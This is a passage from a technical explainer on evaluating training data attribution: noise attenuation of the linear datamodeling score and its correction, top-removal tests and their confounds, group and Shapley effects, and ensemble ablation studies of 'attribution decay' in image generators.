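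Finally, adding the same number to every example's attribution score doesn't change the LDS. Every half contains the same number of examples, so all the predictions shift equally and stay in the same order. In the example above, adding 10 would make the scores 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8, and the correlation would still be 0.8. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method correctly ranks some data above other data, but a method could label every training example as helpful, even if some are harmful, and still get a perfect score.

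### How much noise lowers the score

Halves reduce the noise-to-signal ratio, but they don't make it zero. Simon Vary, Alireza Mousavi-Hosseini and Roger Grosse work out the consequences in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. As before, *F*(*S*) is the expected readout after training on the subset *S*, and each run adds noise ε with an average of zero. An experimenter who averages *R* seeds observes

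$$\bar f(S)=F(S)+\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\varepsilon_r(S).$$

Let *G*(*S*) be the attribution method's prediction. If the retraining runs use different seeds from the models behind the attribution scores, the noise is unrelated to *G*. It then leaves the covariance between prediction and readout unchanged, but it increases the variance of the readout:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(G,\bar f)=\mathrm{Cov}(G,F),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar f)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

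A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Writing λ for the noise-to-signal ratio σ²_ε/σ²_F, we get

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,F)}{\sigma_G\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Statisticians call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904. A perfect method has a true correlation of 1, so the highest expected score is 1/√(1 + λ/*R*). Testing on more subsets doesn't raise this limit, because each averaged readout is still just as noisy.

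To measure λ, Vary and colleagues trained 28,000 models on random halves of three data sets. ResNet-9 is a small image classifier. QNLI is a test in which the language model BERT decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text. The last three rows of the table give the ceiling that follows from the median λ over the queries.

| | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
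|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-9 | BERT | GPT-2 small |
| Starting point | Random weights | Pre-trained | Pre-trained |
| Data in each half | 25,000 images | 25,000 pairs of a question and a sentence | 2,328 chunks of text |
| Passes through the data | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| Subsets × seeds | 300 × 40 | 400 × 20 | 400 × 20 |
| Median λ | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Ceiling with 1 seed | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
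| Ceiling with 5 seeds | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Ceiling with 20 seeds | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

For the median CIFAR-10 query, which half of the data the model trains on accounts for 23% of the variance between single runs, and the seed accounts for the other 77%. Raising the ceiling to 0.95 would take 32 seeds per half, compared with two on QNLI. These figures are for the median query, so half of the queries have a lower ceiling, and the ceiling for an average over all queries may differ somewhat.

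The experiments don't show why λ is lower for the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model may be less noisy than training from scratch, which would fit the finding of Kwok and colleagues that pre-trained networks are much less sensitive to small disturbances. But the CIFAR-10 models, the only ones in the table trained from scratch, also differ from the others in their architecture, type of data and use of random image augmentation. Since λ is a ratio, it could also be lower because the choice of data matters more, rather than because the noise is smaller. The noise was also estimated differently for WikiText-2. Every subset used the same 20 seeds, and Vary and colleagues removed each seed's average effect before estimating the noise, because an effect that raises or lowers all the subsets equally can't change a correlation between them. On the other two data sets, each run had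 its own seed, so any such effect counted as noise.

The same formula can estimate the ceiling for single deletions. If effects add up and the noise stays the same, λ for single deletions from CIFAR-10 would be 12,500 × 3.43, or about 43,000, and the ceiling would be about 0.01 with five seeds and 0.05 with 100. With five seeds, the ceiling would be 0.59 for subsets that retain 90% of the data and 0.23 for subsets that retain 99%. The gap between halves and single deletions is smaller for smaller training sets. For the 1,024 text sequences used by Li and colleagues, halves have only 256 times the variance of single deletions. This and their 50 paired seeds help to explain how they could measure a correlation of about 0.4 with single deletions.

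### Correcting for noise and for too few subsets

Because attenuation follows a known formula, an experimenter can estimate and undo it. The correction by Vary and colleagues requires at least two seeds per subset. They compute the variance between seeds within each subset and average it over the subsets to estimate σ²_ε. They then subtract σ²_ε/*R* from the variance of the averaged readouts between subsets. They use the result, an estimate of the signal variance, in place of the observed variance when they compute the correlation.

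For example, suppose we average two seeds for each subset. These averages have a variance of 2.7 between subsets, and single runs on the same subset have a variance of 3.4. Noise then contributes 3.4/2, or 1.7, of the 2.7, which leaves 1.0 for the signal. If the observed correlation is 0.40, the corrected correlation is 0.40 × √(2.7/1.0), or about 0.66.

The correction changes how best to divide a fixed number of runs between seeds and subsets. Without it, using more seeds per subset reduces the attenuation but leaves fewer subsets, which increases the random error in the correlation. Even with the best compromise, the error bound that Vary and colleagues prove shrinks only with the cube root of the number of runs. With the correction, two seeds per subset are enough, and the bound shrinks with the square root, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many runs instead of 1,000 times as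 many. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the corrected score from two seeds was much less biased than the uncorrected score from 20.

They also use the estimate of λ to add attenuation to a score. Most published scores include the attenuation from some fixed number of seeds, often five, so a new method needs a score with the same attenuation for a fair comparison. They compute the noise-free correlation from two seeds, then lower it by the attenuation that five seeds would cause. Over the three data sets and several attribution methods, this reproduced the conventional, attenuated score as accurately as the usual five-seed procedure, with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs.

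A separate bias comes from the number of subsets. With *M* subsets, the expected value of the ordinary Spearman correlation differs from its true value by

$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho_s)}{M+1},$$

where ρ_s is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often two subsets are in the same order on both lists. Kendall's τ is usually closer to zero than ρ_s, so the bias usually lowers the score. For a true score of 0.5 and bell-shaped data, τ is about 0.35. The bias is then about −0.09 with four subsets but only −0.005 with 100. Averaging over thousands of queries reduces the random error but leaves this bias as it is. Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula that combines the two rank correlations and dates from 1948.

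On CIFAR-10, this second correction made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 uncorrected ones. With only four subsets, the typical error was 3.2% of the score from all 300 subsets. Each readout was an average over all 40 seeds, however, so even four subsets required 160 training runs. Another experiment with five seeds per subset showed similar gains.

The corrections depend on several assumptions. Besides separate seeds for retraining and attribution, the proofs require the results for different subsets to be independent, and the shared seeds on WikiText-2 already depart from this. The noise correction applies to Pearson correlations, while the LDS is a Spearman correlation. To convert between them, Vary and colleagues assume that predictions and readouts jointly follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, in which case

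$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right).$$

They checked this in 220 combinations of data set, method and number of models. The readouts on QNLI and WikiText-2 were not quite Gaussian, but the average scores never differed from the converted values by more than 0.006.

The correction also becomes unreliable when there is very little signal, because it subtracts one large variance from another that is almost equal, and the result can be negative. To prevent extreme values, Vary and colleagues never let the estimated signal variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation. With two seeds per subset, some attenuation therefore remains whenever λ is above 6. No such correction could make up for the noise in an experiment on single deletions from CIFAR-10, where λ may be in the tens of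 thousands.

The reported accuracy also warrants some caution because the noise-free score is unknown. The tests instead compared corrected scores with a reference that was itself a corrected score, computed from other seeds, so they would miss any error common to both. This is probably a small problem on CIFAR-10, because the reference used 20 seeds and needed little correction.

### Reading a published score

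On CIFAR-10 with five seeds and λ at 3.43, even a perfect method would be expected to score only about 0.75 (the ceiling of 0.77, converted to a Spearman correlation), so a score of 0.50 is more than half of what a perfect method would get. The method that scored 0.50 would score about 0.60 with 20 seeds and about 0.65 without noise.

Two papers can therefore report scores that differ by 0.10 for the same method because one trained more models. Park and colleagues used five seeds per subset on all their data sets. Bae and colleagues used 20 for CIFAR-10, 100 for small regression tasks and five for language tasks. They used as many as their resources allowed because the better methods' scores rose as they added seeds, as the attenuation formula predicts. Comparing scores between data sets is even less informative unless the noise is known. A method that scores 0.50 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on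 QNLI, with five seeds for each, may predict the CIFAR-10 results slightly better than the QNLI results.

Comparisons between methods on the same retrained models are safer. For any one query, noise divides every method's Pearson correlation by the same factor, so the differences shrink but the order doesn't change. With λ = 3.43 and five seeds, a true difference of 0.10 appears as 0.077. But the factor varies between queries, so an average over queries gives less weight to the noisy ones. If one method is better on noisy queries and another on the rest, this could reverse the order of their average scores.

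Error bars don't reveal that noise has lowered the score. Park and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling the subsets, which shows how much the score depends on the particular halves drawn. With more subsets, the interval narrows around the lowered score.

A low score can have causes other than noise in retraining. Attribution scores also depend on which trained model is used to compute them. This lowers the LDS in a similar way, and averaging the scores over several models helps. Vary and colleagues could usually forecast the score of a large ensemble to within 0.008 from two of its members. After correction for both kinds of noise, any remaining gap between the LDS and 1 comes from the method's systematic errors and from effects that don't add up. The LDS alone can't separate these two causes, but a datamodel fitted to many networks from the same training procedure gives an idea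 of how well any additive prediction could do.

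## What does removing the highest-ranked examples show?

Retraining on random halves of the data tests a method's whole ranking, but someone who wants to explain a prediction usually looks only at the highest-ranked examples. A top-removal test checks those examples directly. The experimenter deletes the *k* examples with the highest attribution scores for a query, retrains with several seeds, and measures how much the loss on the query rises or whether the prediction flips from right to wrong. Many papers call this a brittleness test because it shows how few deletions are enough to flip a prediction.

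Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) used the brittleness test alongside the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, the paper that introduced LoGRA. They retrained small image classifiers and GPT-2 up to 1,800 times. They point out that the LDS covers all the training data, while the brittleness test checks only whether a method finds the most valuable examples. Two methods that select the same 100 examples get the same result, even if they rank those 100 in a different order or score the rest of the data completely differently. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) still report both kinds of test for GPT-2 in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*.

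### Why a ranked group is easier to read than a single deletion

The effects of well-chosen examples mostly have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the effects of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are additive and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. At the median noise-to-signal ratio that Vary and colleagues measured, the retraining noise has a standard deviation of about 207*s*. The most helpful image has an effect of about 4*s*, a fiftieth of the noise. The 500 most helpful images together have an effect of about 1,330*s*, more than six times the noise. Even if the attribution scores had a correlation of only 0.4 with the true effects, the 500 highest-scoring images would have a combined effect of about 530*s*.

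The direction of the effect is also known in advance. If the ranking is any good, removing the highest-ranked examples should raise the loss, whereas removing a single example could plausibly raise or lower it.

A flipped prediction is easier to explain to a layperson than a change in loss, but coarser as a measure. Jordan's networks disagreed on about 5% of test images when only the seed differed, so a flip in one retrained model may be unrelated to the deleted data. It is safer to train models on several seeds, with and without that data, and compare how often each set predicts correctly.

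*DATE-LM* (2025) describes a version of the test for language models trained on data containing planted false facts, for example that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. After retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, the models repeated the false answers less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler baselines had. The reported rates are averages over five runs, but only answer generation was repeated, not training, so the averaging doesn't reduce retraining noise.

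### Removing both ends of a ranking

For the group removals mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles cut into 232,585 blocks of 512 tokens. They used 10 queries and three paired seeds, and each run made three passes through the remaining data. Within each seed, they kept the remaining blocks in their original order. The highest-scoring blocks should help the query, and the lowest-scoring blocks should harm it.

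The table shows the change in the query's perplexity compared with models trained on all the data. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a rise means a worse prediction.

| Blocks removed | Top of LoRIF's ranking | Top of LoGRA's ranking | Bottom of LoRIF's ranking | Bottom of LoGRA's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
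| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

As expected, removing the top-ranked blocks raises perplexity on the query and removing the bottom-ranked blocks lowers it, even when a quarter of the corpus is removed. The helpful blocks with the largest effect are at the very top of the ranking. Removing the first 128 blocks raises perplexity by about 0.007 per block, roughly thirty times the average of 0.0002 per block from removing the whole top quarter.

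The test is much worse at telling the two methods apart. With 128 blocks removed from the top, the difference between LoRIF and LoGRA was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to +0.05. For top removal, the interval excluded zero only at 25%, where it ran from 0.02 to 0.86. That interval comes from resampling ten queries. Intervals calculated this way from so few values should usually be about a fifth wider, and this one would then include zero. For bottom removal, LoRIF did better at 1%, 10% and 25%, and those intervals would still exclude zero after the same widening. But none of the intervals accounts for having only three seeds.

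Averaging perplexities also gives more weight to difficult queries. A 10% rise adds 2 points to a perplexity of 20 and 10 points to a perplexity of 100, although the change in loss is the same.

### Less data also means fewer training steps

Li and colleagues acknowledge that shorter training confounds the comparison with the full-data models. Every run makes the same number of passes through its data, so at eight blocks per batch, the full-data run takes about 87,200 steps, while a run without a quarter of the blocks takes about 65,400. Some of the 13-point rise may therefore come from the shorter training. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* keeps all the training settings the same, but this doesn't solve the problem if one of those settings is the number of passes.

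The confound from shorter training matters much less for small groups. Removing 128 blocks shortens training by only 48 steps, which can hardly explain a rise of 0.87. Shorter training also can't easily explain the improvement from removing the bottom blocks, since those runs were shortened by just as much. Unless shorter training itself helps the model, the true benefit of removing the bottom quarter is larger than the measured 4.2 points.

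Removing the top-ranked blocks leaves the same number of blocks and training steps as removing equally many bottom-ranked ones, so comparing the two also avoids the confound. For LoRIF, the gap between them is 0.95 points with 128 blocks removed and 17.4 points with 25% removed. The ranking clearly contains information about which blocks help, but the gap doesn't show how much of it comes from losing helpful blocks and how much from losing harmful ones. Separating these effects would require removing random groups of the same size, and Li and colleagues compared their removals only with models trained on the full data.

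*ALinFiK* (2025) includes such a control. The experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on the smaller WikiText-2 collection, then retrained it with five seeds after each of several methods had removed 10% of the data:

| Data removed | Average perplexity | Rise over full data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.660 | – |
| Random | 19.679 | 0.019 |
| Best keyword matches (BM25) | 19.681 | 0.021 |
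| Top of LoGRA's ranking | 19.708 | 0.048 |
| Top of RapidIn's ranking | 19.715 | 0.055 |
| Top of ALinFiK's ranking | 19.717 | 0.056 |

Removing randomly chosen data would have produced a third of the rise seen with the best method. All three attribution methods still did better than random removal, but the changes are tiny. The largest corresponds to a rise of 0.003 in the average loss. The averages don't show the spread between seeds, so we can't tell whether the difference of 0.001 between RapidIn and ALinFiK is meaningful.

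A good control removes several random groups of examples and retrains with several seeds for each, because results also vary from one random group to another. In *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), removing the 2% to 10% of examples with the highest scores lowered accuracy, while random deletions gave more variable results and sometimes raised it.

With enough runs, even a small difference from random removal becomes detectable, so studies also need to report how large the difference is. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which studies image generators, the retrained model generates the query image again after each removal. The paper measures how reliably the new image differs from the one generated after random removal, and how much less it resembles the original. Random removal alone reduced the similarity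 by 2 to 3%. The paper notes that removing the examples a method ranks highest can differ reliably from random removal in its effect and still change the images very little.

Experimenters could instead keep the number of training steps the same, but then the model would see each remaining block more often. To reach 87,200 steps with three quarters of the data, it has to make four passes instead of three. A run that removes data at random and keeps the number of passes fixed matches the top-removal run in the amount of data, the number of passes and the number of steps.

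Even then, top-ranked examples can differ from random ones in ways that have little to do with their individual influence. If the query is about ice hockey, the top group may contain most of the articles on ice hockey, and removing any large group of them might have hurt the model's performance just as much. A control matched for topic removes other articles on the same subject. Removing the keyword matches in *ALinFiK* comes close to this, and it hurt performance hardly more than removing random text. If examples vary in length, the control also needs to match length, because removing longer documents removes more text. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, all blocks had the same length.

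Some examples may also rank highly for almost any query. Choe and colleagues found that plain influence functions often put outliers with unusually large gradients at the top. The experimenter can check for this without more retraining by testing each retrained model on the other queries. If removing the top group for one query hurts performance on the other nine just as much, the group is useful in general and has little to do with that query in particular.

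### Why adding up single effects can misjudge a group

A top-removal test deletes a group of examples, but most attribution methods choose the group by scoring each example separately. This works only if the separate effects predict the joint effect well, and they can fail to do so even when each is measured exactly. In the four-chair example, removing the 3 kg chair lowers the squared error on the 10 kg query by 22.8, and removing the 8.5 kg chair lowers it by 10.3. Removing both lowers it by 22.8 rather than the sum of 33.1, because removing the 3 kg chair alone already reduces the error to zero.

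Joint effects can also be much larger than the sum. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove this for linear regression. If the training set contains *c* identical copies of an example, each with leverage *v*, removing all the copies changes a prediction by

$$\frac{c(1-v)}{1-cv}$$

times as much as removing one. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09, this factor is 91 instead of 10. When only one copy is missing, the other nine still hold the line in place. A ranking by single effects can therefore put every copy far down the list, although the copies matter a great deal as a group.

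Hu and colleagues also describe cancellation, in which removing a group of examples has less effect than removing one of its members. In their example, removing the two points with the largest individual effects changes the prediction less than removing just one of them, because once the first point is gone, removing the second moves the prediction back toward its original value.

The group of examples whose removal has the largest effect may not include the most influential single example. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) illustrates this with a line fitted to five points. Removing the three leftmost points makes the line flat, which is the largest change possible from removing three points. Another point, A, has more influence on its own than any of those three, so a procedure that picks one point at a time starts with A and never finds the best group.

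Summed influence scores can be more accurate on real data than in these constructed examples. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared them with the results of retraining on five data sets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits. They built groups that should be difficult for the method, such as clusters of similar examples and examples with large influence on the same query. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99, though the predictions usually underestimated the size of the effects.

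Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why influence scores correlated so highly with the actual effects of removing data and retraining. They constructed cases where the scores have the opposite sign from an accurate approximation of retraining, so the high correlations must depend on something about the real data sets. They tested only logistic regression, where training has a single best solution and retraining therefore adds no noise, and left neural networks as an open question.

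Adding up individual influence scores has since clearly failed in at least one neural network experiment, which tested how to choose the data to keep. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) used this method to select training images from a pool of 5,000, then trained a small network on them. On MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, that network did worse than one trained on randomly chosen images. The highest-scoring images left out entire classes, so the network couldn't learn them.

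### Exact single effects can choose poor groups

*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) found that true leave-one-out effects did not do best in a top-removal test, even though all the other methods only approximate them. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions about their input values and makes one prediction for each final group, or leaf. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

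Brophy and colleagues compared eight attribution methods, using four popular implementations of boosted trees. For 100 test examples per data set, they removed the training examples that each method ranked highest, between 0.1% and 2% of the training data, and retrained. Removing the examples ranked highest by true leave-one-out effect did only marginally better than removing random examples.

To find out why, they repeated the test, removing one example at a time. Removing the first example raised the loss most for the leave-one-out ranking, as expected, because leave-one-out retraining by definition finds the most influential single example. But the loss then fell and levelled off as more examples were removed. On average, removing the top two examples raised the loss less than removing only the top one.

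This happens because deleting a single example can change one of the questions in a tree, which changes everything below that question and the later trees too. The resulting change in loss is real but specific to that deletion. If a second example is also missing, the trees may change differently and the first effect can disappear. The same probably happens in neural networks, where deleting one example can lead training towards a different solution.

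Results from a method called LeafRefit support this explanation. LeafRefit also removes each example in turn, but it keeps all the questions fixed and recalculates only the predictions in the leaves. It therefore matches retraining less closely, yet it ranked highest in the test with a single query. Because it ignores the rearrangements, it favours training examples that end up in the same leaves as the query, and the effects of those examples combine more predictably.

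Brophy and colleagues also recalculated the scores after each deletion. This improved every method except random removal, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that updating the scores captures some of the interactions between examples. But the leave-one-out ranking still levelled off, and LeafRefit overtook it. Recalculating leave-one-out effects also takes a lot of computation, because each deletion requires retraining once for every remaining example.

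A method can therefore do well in a top-removal test without accurately estimating the effect of removing each example alone, and even perfect estimates don't guarantee a good result. For neural networks, averaging each leave-one-out effect over many random seeds should remove much of the noise and might produce better groups to remove, but the effect of removing a group could still differ from the sum of its examples' individual effects.

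## If removing data changes nothing, did the data have no influence?

Even if averaging over unlimited seeds removed all the noise and showed that an example's expected leave-one-out effect was exactly zero, the example might still have helped to produce the prediction. A leave-one-out effect measures what the example adds to all the other data, which depends on whether the other data can take its place.

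K and Søgaard illustrate this with a drawing of a classifier's decision boundary, the line where its prediction changes from one class to the other. Removing either of two green triangles hardly moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely. The same is true of two red triangles. Each triangle has almost no leave-one-out effect only because the other is still there, so K and Søgaard call it misleading to say the triangles are not influential. This can happen even in convex problems, where retraining adds no noise.

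### Substitutes and complements

Two training examples are substitutes if either alone has the same effect as both together. For example, two copies of a document that gives the location of a company's head office are substitutes. Two examples are complements if each is useful only together with the other. For example, one document might say that the head office is in Tartu and another that Tartu is in Estonia, while the query asks which country the office is in. The table gives invented expected losses for a pair of documents, A and B, in each situation.

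| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with neither document | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Loss with only A | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Loss with only B | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Loss with both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out effect of A | 0 | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out effect of B | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum of the two effects | 0 | 3.0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Removing both documents raises the loss by 1.5 whether the documents are substitutes or complements. The effects of removing each document alone add up to 0 for the substitutes and to 3, twice the joint effect, for the complements.

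Removing an example can also have no effect because the training set lacks other data that the example needs to make a difference. If the training set contained the document about the head office but nothing about where Tartu is, removing that document would change nothing. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a few hundred archaic bird names had little effect on a language model's general style by themselves, but had a large effect when the training set also contained thousands of current bird names.

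An experimenter can find out whether two examples substitute for each other by removing both, but first has to suspect that they do. A set of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs, too many to test each one by retraining. And if the training set has three copies of a document, removing any two of them still changes nothing.

### What Shapley values measure instead

Shapley values avoid giving duplicates a score of zero. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. For training data, imagine starting with an empty training set, adding the examples one at a time in random order, and retraining after each addition. The Shapley value of *z* is the average fall in the query's loss at the moment when *z* joins. If *L*(*S*) is the expected loss after training on the subset *S* of a data set *D* with *n* examples,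 the value is

$$\phi(z)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[L(S)-L(S\cup\{z\})\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the examples in *S* come before *z*.

With two substitutes, whichever document comes first lowers the loss by 1.5 and the second doesn't change it. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 0.75. With two complements, the first doesn't change the loss and the second lowers it by 1.5, so each also has a value of 0.75. The values always add up to the total fall in loss between training on nothing and training on everything, which makes them attractive for dividing credit or payment.

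A Shapley value of 0.75 for document A doesn't show whether deleting it would do no harm or raise the loss by 1.5. Shapley values divide the whole data set's effect among its examples, while a leave-one-out effect predicts the result of one deletion, so neither can be used to test the other.

The choice of subsets matters more as the number of copies grows. With ten copies of a document, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value of 0.15. In random halves of a large data set, a copy makes a difference only when the other nine are all missing, which happens in about one of every 512 halves, so its average effect is about 0.003. Shapley values are larger because they give every subset size equal weight, including sizes so small that a model trained on them would be almost useless. Computing Shapley values exactly would require training on all 2ⁿ subsets of the n training examples.

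Methods that follow the course of training divide the credit differently. K and Søgaard point out that a method which credits each fall in loss to the example used at that step may give more credit to whichever triangle was used first. Methods that compare gradients at fixed checkpoints give two similar triangles similar scores.

### Removing an image's influence without retraining

Exact duplicates are an extreme case. How often ordinary outputs depend on no single piece of training data is less obvious. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) studied this in diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each of many steps, a network estimates the noise and the model removes some of it, until an image remains.

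Dai and Gifford replaced the single network with an ensemble, usually of 22 networks, and averaged their estimates. Each network trained on about half of the data. They divided the data into sources, such as one image or all the images by one artist, and assigned each source to a different combination of networks. To remove a source, they switched off every network that had trained on it and used the remaining networks to generate the image again from the same random noise.

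A smaller ensemble shows why this works. With four networks, each of six sources can be assigned to a different pair. Removing the source assigned to networks 1 and 2 leaves networks 3 and 4, which were not trained on it. At least one of these two was trained on each of the other five sources, so no other source is removed entirely. With 22 networks and 11 per source, there are 705,432 combinations, more than enough for every data set in the study. This procedure takes 22 training runs, whereas retraining would take one run for every source.

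The ensembles generated images about as good as those of single models by a standard measure of quality, although they did worse with very little data. Dai and Gifford trained 23 of them:

| Collection | Training images | One source |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 256 to 8,192 | One image |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 500 or 50,000 | One image |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | About 15,400 or 162,770 | One person |
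| MetFaces (faces from artworks) | 1,336 | One artist |
| ArtBench (artworks) | 6,414 or 50,000 | One artist |

For each generated image *y*, they computed the alternative image that the ensemble produces without source *s*, and repeated this for every source. The counterfactual radius is the distance to the alternative that differs most:

$$r(y)=\max_s\,\lVert y-y_{-s}\rVert .$$

A small radius means that no single removal changes the image much.

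### Attribution decay

The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. Extrapolating this trend to 100 million training images gives a radius of about 7. If brightness values run from 0 to 1, each value in a 256-by-256 colour image would then typically change by about 1.6% of the range, which Dai and Gifford consider imperceptible.

That result is based on differences between pixel values. Dai and Gifford also tried four measures designed to reflect visual similarity or content, and the trend was weaker, with p-values of 0.0002, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.14. Only six generated images come from each of the two CIFAR ensembles with 50,000 training images, because computing 50,000 alternatives for one image can take days.

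Dai and Gifford published an extended study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026 and called the trend "attribution decay". According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the study covers 24 ensembles, and the decay is statistically significant whether one compares pixels or meaning. The decay also appeared in models that generate images from text prompts.

Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* describes two generated images from the extended study. The first came from a model trained on 1,336 artworks, and its closest match in the training data was a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing everything by Campin changed the image substantially. The second came from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, and its closest match was by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the image essentially unchanged. With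 tens of thousands of training images, the closest match was almost never the source with the largest effect.

We would expect some decay because one source is a smaller share of a larger data set. MIT reports that the decay persisted when the researchers kept the removed fraction constant, so the shrinking share can't be the whole explanation. But the remaining decay doesn't prove that the data are redundant. Suppose again that a model predicts the mean of its *n* training values, which have a standard deviation of 10. Removing a random tenth of them typically moves the prediction by about 0.33 when *n* is 100 and 0.033 when *n* is 10,000. The removed fraction is the same, and no value substitutes for another. The shift is smaller because high and low values cancel more completely in a larger random group.

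According to Kaptur, Dai and Gifford nonetheless favour redundancy as the explanation, though they offer it as a conjecture. If many training images share the features that shape an output, the rest can make up for any one that is missing. If so, removing near-duplicates from a training set, which developers often do to reduce memorisation, could make outputs easier to attribute.

### From "no change" to "unattributable"

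In the 2024 study, Dai and Gifford call an image unattributable if its radius is exactly zero. A zero radius is practically impossible when brightness can vary continuously, so they trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. They divided these digits into 190 sources of about 316 each. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical whichever source they removed. For ordinary images, they propose calling an output nearly unattributable if its radius is below a threshold that depends on the purpose.

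According to MIT, Dai argues that if removing a source leaves the output unchanged, that source did not affect the output. If this holds for every source when each is removed on its own, the argument goes, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

The first step fails whenever sources can substitute for one another. Suppose a committee passes a motion by seven votes to two. No single vote was necessary, because the motion would still have passed by six to three if one of the seven had voted against it. But the seven votes together did affect the result, since the motion would have failed if three of them had gone the other way. In the same way, a generated image can depend on many sources jointly without depending on any one of them.

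Dai and Gifford's definition allows for this, because it says that an unattributable image cannot be attributed to any *single* source. They list as a limitation that they did not study removing several sources together. But in one check they treated each class of image as one source and removed a whole class, by ablation or by retraining, and the models generally produced fewer images of that class. (Pullovers seemed to become more common after retraining without them, probably because the classifier that counted the images confused them with dresses and shirts.) The handwritten sevens together affect whether the model draws sevens, even though removing one of thousands may change nothing.

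The MIT article's claim that the connection between an output and its training data "has disappeared" is therefore too strong. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which all of Picasso's work is missing from the training data and a generated image still resembles a Picasso. This wouldn't show that the connection has disappeared either, because the resemblance most likely comes from reproductions and imitations that belong to other sources. Kaptur makes this point about the *Mona Lisa*. Deleting one file would not remove the painting from a large collection, which contains many reproductions, crops and descriptions of it.

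For such outputs, it is better to ask which groups of examples matter. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the effect of leaving out a whole group of training images, such as an artistic style or a type of object, by training an existing diffusion model a little further so that it unlearns the group. One could also ask how much other data must be removed before removing a given source makes a difference. For a green triangle in K and Søgaard's drawing, only one other triangle must be removed first.

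### Ordinary models

Dai and Gifford's method removes a source exactly, because the remaining networks never trained on it. But it also discards about half of the ensemble, so it doesn't give the ordinary leave-one-out effect. In the four-network example, removing the source that trained networks 1 and 2 makes the source that trained networks 3 and 4 more prominent, since it has now trained every remaining network instead of half of them. The image can therefore change even if the removed source was irrelevant. This tends to make the radius too large, which doesn't undermine the finding that some radii are tiny but makes a large change harder to interpret. Part of the decay may therefore occur because networks trained on different halves of a larger data set resemble each other more.

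The ensembles for the artworks and some of the celebrity photographs used a component of the image generator Stable Diffusion to compress images before training and decompress them afterwards. That component's original training data may have included some of the same images, and switching off networks in the ensemble doesn't remove their influence on the component. Dai and Gifford therefore also trained their own compressor, on separate photographs, for two of the CelebA ensembles.

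Retraining noise is also a bigger problem for an ordinary model than for an ensemble, where averaging over the 11 or more networks that remain removes much of it. If a developer retrained a single network without an image, the output would probably change even if the image's expected effect were zero.

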